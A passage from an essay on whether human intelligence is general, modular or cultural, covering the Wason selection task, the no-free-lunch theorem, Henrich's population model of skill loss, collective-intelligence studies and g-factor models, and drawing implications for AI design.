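Carruthers also shows how a simple module could work on any subject. It takes the animal's strongest desire, say to eat a nut, and searches for a belief about what would achieve this, such as that cracking the shell would. It then checks whether the animal can crack the shell now. If not, it looks for a way to make that possible, and after a fixed number of steps without success it moves to the next desire. The module can take in beliefs about anything but can do very little with them. Carruthers acknowledges that human planning is different, since people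 combine facts freely and reason in many ways. He hopes that language and a few additions will account for the difference, which is a large part of what makes people seem general.

### The Wason selection task

The most famous evidence for a reasoning module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

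The answer is A and 8. A card breaks the rule if it has an A on one side and a number other than 7 on the other. The A might have a different number on its back, and the 8 might have an A. The 7 does not matter, because the rule allows other letters to go with 7. Most people choose A and 7, or only A. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that about 10% get it right.

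In another version, people imagine that they are police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards show beer, Coke, an age under 19 and an age over 19. Most people correctly choose the beer and the younger age, even though the logic is the same. Familiar rules that merely described something did not reliably make the task easier, although psychologists had first thought that familiar subjects did.

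Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used the task to test an evolutionary hypothesis. People who trade favours need to notice cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. She predicted that people would do well whenever breaking the rule meant cheating, even if the rule was unfamiliar, and most did. She concluded that they were using a specialised mechanism for social exchange rather than logic. Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002), in *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, gave the test to the Shiwiar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and presented the results as further support. A skill that appears in very different societies probably does not depend on Western schooling, but a general capacity would also be found everywhere.

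A better test separates looking for cheats from reasoning logically. The University of Pennsylvania's *Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task* describes one by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, which uses the rule that an employee who gets a pension must have worked for the firm long enough. Logically, only an employee with a pension and too little service breaks this rule. People who imagine themselves as the employer look for that case, but people who imagine themselves as an employee tend to look for someone with enough service and no pension, which the rule as worded allows. This result fits a mechanism for detecting cheats, but it also fits how people ordinarily understand pension rules, since most people would take this one as a promise to pay everyone who qualifies.

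Sperber and colleagues think the whole pattern comes from how people understand what they read. A reader draws consequences from a rule in the order they come to mind, stops when the rule seems relevant enough, and chooses the cards that bear on those consequences. Readers think of an A with a 7 in the letters-and-numbers version, but of an underage drinker in the beer version, because that story is about catching one. People succeed when the wording or the story makes them think of the combination that the rule forbids.

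This explanation also covers a result that has nothing to do with cheating. If the rule is that a card with an A does *not* have a 7, about 60% of people answer correctly. The right cards are now A and 7, the same pair that most people wrongly choose in the original version. The word "not" draws attention to the combination the rule excludes. On this account, a suitable story should produce correct answers on any subject. For example, if a railway engineer says after a near-collision that the signal is red whenever a train is on the line, most listeners will probably think at once of a train and a green signal. Sperber and colleagues report four experiments whose results match this prediction, all using rules that describe something rather than permit or forbid it.

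They also point out that in the card puzzle people have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas in the beer puzzle the rule is in force and people have to find out who is breaking it. Comparing the two therefore does not isolate the effect of cheating. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos*, dealt with this by giving the same people the same rule in both forms, and their results favoured the explanation from relevance.

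Choosing only the A is also more reasonable than it may seem. If the A and the 8 each have an even chance of breaking the rule, independently of each other, this choice gives the wrong verdict only when the A obeys the rule and the 8 breaks it. That happens a quarter of the time, so the verdict is right in at least 75% of cases. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, go further and explain relevance itself by how much information people can expect from a card. In everyday life, the best way to check whether all ravens are black is to look at ravens rather than at things that aren't black.

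Cosmides's results are weak evidence for a cheat-detecting module, because people also do well on tasks where nobody could cheat. They are not evidence for a general reasoning ability either, because understanding language may itself be a specialised process, as Sperber and colleagues say. Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) argues for modules throughout the mind.

### The case for specialised AI

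In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues used the idea that people are specialised to argue that AI should specialise too. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that calling people general is circular, because it defines generality by what people can do and then finds that people have it. They think that people learn quickly only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Walking feels easy and chess feels hard because people's ancestors needed to walk and did not need to play chess, yet chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is now not particularly difficult.

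The claim about an evolved range is stronger than anything Cosmides and Tooby say. They accept that people can solve problems they did not evolve to solve, and they suggest that chess and programming draw on a varied mixture of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. They also say that people are generally poor at such tasks. That may be true of the average person's chess, but people did not evolve to program either, and those who wrote the chess programs evidently learned to do it. Either the evolved range includes programming, in which case it is hard to see what it excludes, or people can learn important things outside it.

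Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis's Turing-machine argument by pointing out that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The reply is fair, but it applies equally to every machine that anyone could build, including the machines Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, so it cannot show that people are unusually specialised. Nearly all possible problems are also random tables of answers with no pattern to learn, so being unable to solve them has little practical importance.

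### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as the claim that no single method works best for every problem. The theorem itself is more precise. A problem $f$ gives each of a finite number of candidate solutions one of a finite number of scores. A method tries candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the scores so far to choose the next. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

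$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $d_m^y$ is the list of scores that the method has found after $m$ tries, and the sum covers every possible problem, each with equal weight. Any particular list of scores is as likely with one method as with the other, so however one judges success from the scores, all methods do equally well on average.

Suppose that three boxes, A, B and C, may each contain a coin. Ann and Bob may each open two boxes, and both start with A. If Ann finds a coin she opens B next, and otherwise C. Bob does the opposite. Over the eight possible arrangements of coins, each finds an average of one coin. Now suppose that A and B either both contain a coin or are both empty. This single regularity makes Ann's method better than Bob's. In the four arrangements that remain, Ann finds 2, 2, 1 and 0 coins, an average of 1.25, and Bob finds 2,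 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.75.

The world has many regularities. Objects persist, causes resemble one another, and things that are close together tend to be alike. A method that relies on such broad regularities can do better than chance at farming, medicine and engineering without being designed for any of them. The theorem does not apply here, because it gives the same weight to a world without regularities. It also does not apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments.

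Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that a method succeeds by making the right assumptions about its problem, which is the correct lesson of the theorem. But they are wrong to infer that generality is intractable, because the right assumptions may be broad. They also argue that limited energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a student who learns algebra can use it in both physics and accounting without learning it again.

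Experiments can measure how much tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks have a common structure, but it can worsen performance when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network. They also cite AlphaFold, the program that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. Its success shows that a specialised system can perform very well, but not that a broader system must be bad at the same task.

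### "Adaptable" and "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as a replacement for AGI. They define it as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

Such a system would be more general than AGI, which only has to match people. The proposal does not require breadth, since the system does not need all its skills ready in advance, but it does require a general ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they object to the word "general" and to human performance as the standard. They also face his problem of choosing the tasks, because they do not define "useful". They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI for needing an ever-growing set of tests, but checking that a system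 could adapt to any human task would require the same.

The no-free-lunch theorem is no reason to prefer the new term. An adaptable system learns no better than any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the system to useful tasks, which is reasonable, but a supporter of AGI can make the same restriction.

The choice of words reflects a disagreement about design. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and they expect fast learning to need a variety of models. A developer could follow this advice by building a separate specialist for each job. But if one system is to learn either job on demand, the part that turns it into a specialist has to work for both.

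## The view that human generality comes from groups and culture

On the third view of human range, people can do so much because they think together and learn what earlier generations worked out. A trainee electrician is a typical case. She becomes a specialist largely because other people teach her. She uses tools and wiring rules that she did not invent, and she can ask a colleague when she is stuck.

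Writers who hold this view often conflate three ideas. *Distributed cognition* is thinking divided among several people and their tools. *Collective intelligence* is a group's ability to do better than its best member working alone. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one person could invent. Any of these can occur without the others. A ship's crew may divide up a calculation that each sailor could do alone. A jury may reach a better verdict than its best juror would have alone, but pass nothing on to the next jury. A hermit with a library benefits from cumulative culture without belonging to a group.

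### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship in November 1980 to study its steam engineers when he spent most of a day on the bridge, watching the crew bring it into Puget Sound. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, describes how the navigation team of a ship he calls the *Palau* works out its position near land. Up to ten people take part, and they usually repeat the procedure every three minutes:

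1. A crew member announces over the intercom the moment at which to measure.
2. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument called an alidade, which shows each landmark's bearing, or compass direction from the ship.
3. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.
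5. The ship is where the lines cross. The plotter uses its course and speed to predict where it will be next.

Suppose a lighthouse is due east of a ship and a church tower is due north. The ship must be on the line that runs west from the lighthouse and on the line that runs south from the tower, so it is where they meet. A third landmark provides a check, because two lines would cross even if a sailor had misread one bearing, but three lines will almost never meet at a point unless all the readings are right.

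The plotter doesn't need to see the lighthouse to plot the ship's position, because sailors at the alidades supply the bearings, and they don't need to know where the ship is. Hutchins concludes that the team's cognitive properties differ from those of its members. However, a single sailor can carry out the whole procedure far from land, so dividing the work mainly makes it faster and more reliable.

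A stronger case arose when the *Palau*'s gyrocompass failed and the team had to use a magnetic compass. For each landmark, somebody had to add the ship's compass heading, a correction for the ship's magnetism, a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the landmark's direction relative to the bow. If these are 230°, 3°, 14° and 100°, the true bearing is 347°. Adding the first three numbers once and reusing the total for all three landmarks takes five additions instead of nine. According to Hutchins, the sailors tried different orders of addition and different ways of sharing the work, and after a few dozen bearings settled on an efficient division that none of them had planned.

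The team had therefore found a method that no individual had designed. But every sailor could already add, and the chart and the procedure came from people who were not on board. Micronesian navigators developed a quite different procedure, described in a review in Times Higher Education, which treats the canoe as still and the islands as moving past it. A newcomer to either crew could learn its procedure in months but would find it very hard to invent in a lifetime. Distributed cognition alone does not explain where such procedures come from.

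### Groups compared with their best members

A jury can do better than any of its members would alone when each knows something different. One juror may remember that there was no moon on the night of the burglary, another may know that the last bus had already left, and each can tell the rest. But a jury can also do worse than its best member if the others follow someone who is confident but wrong.

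Anita Woolley and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how capable groups are, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence and with that of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, shared speaking turns more equally, and included more women.

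Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disagreed in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies of 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in the same year and found little support for a single factor. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl and colleagues including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supports the factor and reports that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger sample makes it likely that some groups are generally better than others, but researchers still dispute how much of this comes from the members' own intelligence.

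Even a strong factor would not show that groups are more intelligent than their members, because the factor only measures differences between groups. If every group did slightly worse than its best member would have done alone, some groups could still outperform others on every task.

A better test compares groups with individuals on the same problem. David Moshman and Molly Geil did this in 1998 with the letters-and-numbers version of Wason's card puzzle. Of the people who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six. If each group had adopted the right answer whenever one member would have found it alone, about 40% would have succeeded. Discussion therefore seems to have produced some correct answers that no member would have reached alone, although there were only 20 groups. The puzzle suits discussion because people can recognise the right answer once somebody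 explains it. Groups lack this advantage in some other tasks, such as brainstorming, where the number of ideas per person falls as the group grows.

### Henrich's model of skill and population size

Some achievements are beyond any group that starts from nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples, both of which many people developed by building on one another's work over time. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this process to a ratchet, which can turn forwards but not back.

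Skills can also be lost, however, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a model of when this happens. Suppose that $N$ people want to learn to make fishing nets and all copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than she is, because they miss or misunderstand part of what she does. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation copies the best of them, and so on. The average skill then changes in each generation by

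$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far the typical learner falls short of the person everyone copies, and $\beta$ is how widely the learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that these results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the upper end. The typical learner is at the peak of the curve, and the best of $N$ learners is on average $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ above it. This distance grows with $N$ because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. The equation subtracts $\alpha$ from this distance.

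Skill improves if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires a population above

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

For a skill with $\alpha/\beta = 7$, this is about 616 people, and for a slightly harder skill with $\alpha/\beta = 8$, about 1,670. If a population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people will keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one. The model also implies that varied mistakes are useful, because a larger $\beta$ makes it more likely that somebody improves on the original.

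Henrich assumes in the model that people everywhere have the same fixed mental abilities, so differences in what they can do come from how many others they can learn from. Each extra person adds less than the one before, because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, $N$. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

### The dispute over Tasmania

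Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People first walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappear. Henrich estimates that there were about 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, and that 800 to 1,000 of them would have been learning any one skill from each other.

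Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians dropped tools they did not need in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. If the model were right, the Tasmanians should first have lost things that are harder to make, but they went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. Henrich himself says that the Tasmanians had either lost the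 other missing tools or never developed them, and a tool they never had is not evidence of decline. Even the evidence that they once fished is uncertain, because the fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that Henrich had already allowed for this. If people copy the expert only a proportion $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, $p$ multiplies the right-hand side of the equation. This slows change but does not alter the critical population unless $p$ is zero. They add that people usually learn from their parents first and later from anyone noticeably better.

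This reply only partly succeeds, because the revised equation assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lost as much as they do when copying an expert, average skill would decline in a population at the original threshold, since some learners would copy a less skilled person and lose just as much. Henrich's result would still broadly hold, but the critical population would be larger.

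Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other cause, such as the risk of food running out. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues reply that a census is the wrong measure because tool complexity depends on how many people share information, including neighbours who speak other languages. This reply fits the theory but makes it harder to test, since contact with neighbours could explain away almost any negative result. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, adds a theoretical reason for caution. In a model where each learner knows only a realistic number of people, that number usually matters more than the size of the population.

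The link between population size and toolkits seems to depend on the type of society. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. For hunter-gatherers, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that risk predicts toolkits better than population density does.

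Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model. Henrich and colleagues left the details of that case for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), their critics Vaesen, Collard and colleagues narrowed their own claim, explaining that they object to using population size to explain the archaeological record but do not reject its relevance to culture outright. Even if population size had no effect on how fast skills improved, people could still owe most of their skills to earlier generations.

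### Arrowheads, nets and paper planes

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net. After each attempt, players could see the others' scores and watch how one of them had made their tool. The table gives the number of groups in which nobody was still making the net at the end. The last column shows what would happen if every player independently had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads.

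| Group size | Groups | Groups that lost the net | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The larger groups kept the net more often, but only about as often as chance would predict for their size. A skill survives if even one person keeps it up, and a group of 16 has more people who might. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse for their size. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answers that Andersson and Read had estimated each player's chances from groups whose members influenced one another. He estimates that players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make the net, though the difference was not statistically significant. He also argues that the effect of numbers alone is enough to support Henrich's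 theory, which relies mainly on that effect. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the experiment gives little reason to think that being in a larger group made individual players more capable.

Larger groups can also make learning harder. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues asked 543 students to make paper planes. Some worked in chains of eight generations, in which each student studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Others worked alone, each making eight planes in a row.

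Over the eight generations, flights became 1.21 metres longer when students saw one earlier plane. Flights did not improve significantly when students saw two or four, even though the best plane in the first generation of these larger groups tended to fly further. Fay and colleagues found that students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, and suggested that having several to remember overloaded them. Students who worked alone improved by 1.38 metres, but each had eight tries instead of one, so this is not a fair comparison.

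The two experiments may have had different results because Derex's players could look at the scores and choose one person to copy, whereas Fay's students had to study every plane, good or bad. A large population may be useful only if learners can easily tell whom to copy and ignore the rest. School textbooks and product reviews help people do this today.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

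Henrich's net-makers need to recognise a good net but not to know why it is good. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping rail, and people could slide a weight along each spoke towards the centre or the rim. CNRS, the French research organisation, explains that the wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle and accelerates more if its centre of mass starts high up.

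Fourteen chains of five people worked on the wheel. Each person had five tries and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs tested whether they understood the effect of moving weights towards the axle, and the other five tested the effect of the centre of mass. Derex and colleagues had predicted that the wheels would get faster but that understanding would not improve, and this is what they found.

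In another version, people could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did not noticeably speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who received them explored fewer arrangements. Incomplete inherited explanations can therefore hold learners back, even when the inherited wheel is good.

François Osiurak and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that people's understanding did improve as the wheel got faster. They argue that people use what they know about physical objects to make sense of the devices they inherit, and that social learning mostly gives them things to reason about. Together, the two results suggest that understanding is not always necessary for improvement but often accompanies it.

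The wheel is also an easy case, because it has only four parts to adjust and the experimenters told everyone exactly how fast it went. When results are slow or unclear, people can pass on a useless practice for centuries, as European doctors did with bloodletting. They had to compare patients carefully to discover that it usually did harm, and designing such comparisons requires some idea of what could cause a patient to recover.

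### Thinking skills that people learn from others

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn even some of their ways of thinking from others. She compares these to reading, which children learn only with instruction. Yet a practised reader recognises words quickly and can't look at a familiar word without reading it, two of Fodor's marks of a module.

Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds develop in a similar way. To imitate a frown, for example, a baby must connect the sight of a frown with the feeling of making one, although she can't see her own face. Heyes proposes that the baby learns this connection when adults copy her expressions and when she looks in a mirror. On this account, the inborn differences between people and other animals are fairly small, and include a greater interest in faces and voices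 and a better capacity for associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another).

In *Instinct or gadget*, Sperber objects that Heyes treats evidence of cultural learning as evidence that a skill did not evolve, although a skill could be both learned and evolved. A child learns French from French speakers, but she may do so with a mechanism that evolved for learning languages. So evidence that children need other people to acquire a skill does not show that a general learning process is enough.

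If Heyes is right, the three explanations of human range fit together closely, because a domain-general learning process acquires specialised mechanisms and culture determines which ones. An adult's score on a reasoning test would also not measure what she could do without other people, since she may have learned some of the reasoning from them.

### The 2026 essay on collective intelligence and AI

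Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the cultural view to AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They write that human intelligence "is already a collective property, not an individual one", and that each great advance came from a new way of combining minds. Language let knowledge accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the economy, but the system he worked in could manage that economy. They expect AI to advance in the same way, through societies of people and AI agents rather than through one enormous mind.

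Their history combines the three claims from the start of this section. The scribe is an example of distributed cognition, and language is an example of cumulative culture. They cite Woolley's study for the idea that intelligence depends on different perspectives, but that study did not compare groups with their best members. One of their examples also counts against their claim that earlier advances did not come from better individual brains. They cite the link between intelligence and group size in primates, but the main evidence for that link is that primates in larger groups have a relatively larger neocortex, which is a difference between individual brains.

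Evans and colleagues' evidence from AI comes from reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in these steps, with different voices that question and correct one another. When researchers strengthened this pattern, the models solved more hard problems. Evans and colleagues also report that models develop this pattern when developers reward them only for correct answers.

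This suggests that argument is a useful way to reason, but the whole debate takes place in one network, so a single system can gain some of the benefits of a group without consulting other minds. The network learned from text by millions of people, so its ability to argue may still be a product of culture. The example is stronger evidence that individuals learn from others how to reason than that intelligence belongs only to groups.

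### Why culture needs capable learners

The main objection to the cultural view is that culture is useful only to those who can learn it. A dog that grows up in a chemist's house does not learn chemistry, and apes raised in human homes also fall far short of children. Somebody also had to make each discovery before others could copy it. People may therefore have a rich culture because they were already unusually intelligent, rather than the other way round.

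Supporters of the cultural view accept that individuals need ability. In *Can technology improve even though people* (2019), the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who worked on the wheel experiment, says that intelligence is important for human adaptation but that "it is not enough." He points to kayaks and fishing weirs, which people in small villages developed without laboratories. Even modern science has difficulty explaining them. If people keep small improvements over generations, no one person needs to be clever enough to design a kayak.

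The deaths of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills in 1861 illustrate his point. They ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably did not prepare it in the way that removes most of the danger. The Yandruwandha did, although nobody had yet discovered vitamins. Burke and Wills were capable adults whose lives depended on solving the problem, but they lacked the generations of trial and error behind the local recipe.

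People 40,000 years ago probably had much the same brains as people today, but none of them could program or do chemistry. The range of human skills has grown enormously since then with little change in the brain, so the growth must be due mainly to culture. The brain's contribution may still be large, however, because those early brains must already have had the capacity to learn such skills.

Culture changes how much that capacity has to do. Unlike the learner with no built-in preferences, a child whose grandmother tells her which mushrooms are safe doesn't have to search through every possible rule for sorting them. She needs to understand her grandmother, trust her and recognise the same mushrooms in the wood. These abilities help her learn almost anything that someone else already knows, but they would not have been enough for the first person to find out which mushrooms were poisonous.

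## What correlated test scores show about people and AI models

A child who learns quickly from her grandmother will probably also learn quickly from teachers and books, so she should do better than other children in many subjects. Test scores follow this pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this the *positive manifold* and have since found it in many populations and sets of tests.

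Spearman thought that a single general ability produced the correlations between people's test scores. If he was right, the correlations would be strong evidence that people have one general capacity to learn and reason. But the same correlations can arise without one. Researchers who study language models have the same problem, because the models' scores also correlate, often more strongly than people's.

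### Extracting a general factor

A correlation, $r$, is 1 if plotting one score against another gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose a psychologist gives $K$ tests to a large group of people and rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is $K$. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise she could increase the variance just by using larger weights. The component's variance divided by $K$ is its share of the total variance.

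If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the best weights are all equal, at $1/\sqrt{K}$. The tests then contribute $1/K$ each, or 1 in total. Each test also correlates with $K-1$ others, which adds $(K-1)r$. The share is therefore

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives figures for language models that can be used to check the formula. For four benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.90, the formula gives 92.5% and Krakauer reports 92%. For an average correlation of 0.73, both figures are 80%.

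These shares are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests as well as the correlations. With four uncorrelated tests, the first component would still account for 25% of the variance, because each test contributes a quarter of the total. A correlation of 0.4 between every pair of tests gives a share of 55% with four tests but 43% with twenty. If the correlations are unequal, the formula gives only a minimum, because weighting the tests unequally may then capture more of the variance than weighting them equally.

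*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that *g* usually accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores. Much of the rest also has a structure. Tests correlate more closely if they use the same material, such as words or numbers, or the same operation, such as memorising, as *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll combined hundreds of data sets into a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The scores are therefore compatible with both general and specialised abilities.

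The *g* factor describes differences between people, so it does not reflect anything that all people have equally. Nearly every child can learn a language, for example, so this ability contributes little to *g*, although people could do far less without it. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues warn in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) against inferring from a single factor that the brain has a single module for general intelligence.

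### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's explanation by showing that a general factor needs no general cause. Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 elements, which Thomson called "bonds", and that having one good element says nothing about the quality of the others. Each test draws on a random half of the elements, and a person's score is their sum. Two tests use 500 elements each and have about 250 in common, so they correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. By the formula, five such tests have a first component of

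$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 60\%$$

This is at the top of the human range, although the elements are independent and only about 31 of the 1,000 are used in all five tests. In Thomson's original version, each test drew a fixed number of elements. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that giving each element an independent chance of inclusion is easier, and nearly equivalent when there are many elements.

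In this model, tests that each draw on a fraction $p$ of the elements correlate at $p$. For a vocabulary test and a puzzle about shapes to correlate at 0.4, each would have to use two-fifths of all the elements. That is hard to believe if the elements are whole skills, but easier if they are small operations, such as holding a word in mind or comparing two things.

*Measuring mental capacity* finds that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two give very different accounts of the brain. Tredoux (2025), defending Spearman, replies that Thomson did not claim to describe how the mind physically works, and that his theory amounts to Spearman's from a different starting point. This may be true of the mathematics, but the models differ on what happens when somebody improves. Strengthening Spearman's general ability would help with every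 test, whereas strengthening one of Thomson's elements would help only with the tests that use it.

### Mutualism and process overlap

Van der Maas and his collaborators have proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{L_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{L_i}$$

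Here $x_i$ is the level of one ability, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, and $L_i$ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. The first term describes growth that speeds up and then levels off at the limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives:

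$$x_i = L_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose a girl's vocabulary would reach 10 and her reasoning 6 if each developed alone, but each ability adds a quarter of its own level to the other. They settle at about 12.3 and 9.1. A second girl's reasoning would also reach 6 alone, but her vocabulary would reach 14, and she ends up at about 16.5 for vocabulary and 10.1 for reasoning. Her reasoning is better than the first girl's only because her larger vocabulary helped it. If the levels the two abilities would reach alone vary equally widely and independently across children, the final levels correlate at 0.47.

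Van der Maas and colleagues show that if all abilities help one another equally, the result is mathematically identical to a single factor that influences every test equally. Even weak and patchy help is enough to make all the correlations positive. This matters because practising one skill usually improves others only slightly, and mainly related ones. Gilles Gignac objects that *g* is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism implies that correlations should strengthen as children grow. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premises, and the model predicts other known findings, such as that tests in early childhood are poor predictors of later intelligence.

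Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory* is closer to Thomson's model, but it says what the elements are. Some are domain-general processes of attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Others are specific to a domain, such as words or space. Many tests use the attention processes and fewer use any particular domain-specific one, but no process is necessary for every question. The theory gives a person's chance of answering a question as a product:

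$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{l} \frac{e^{s_l}}{1 + e^{s_l}}$$

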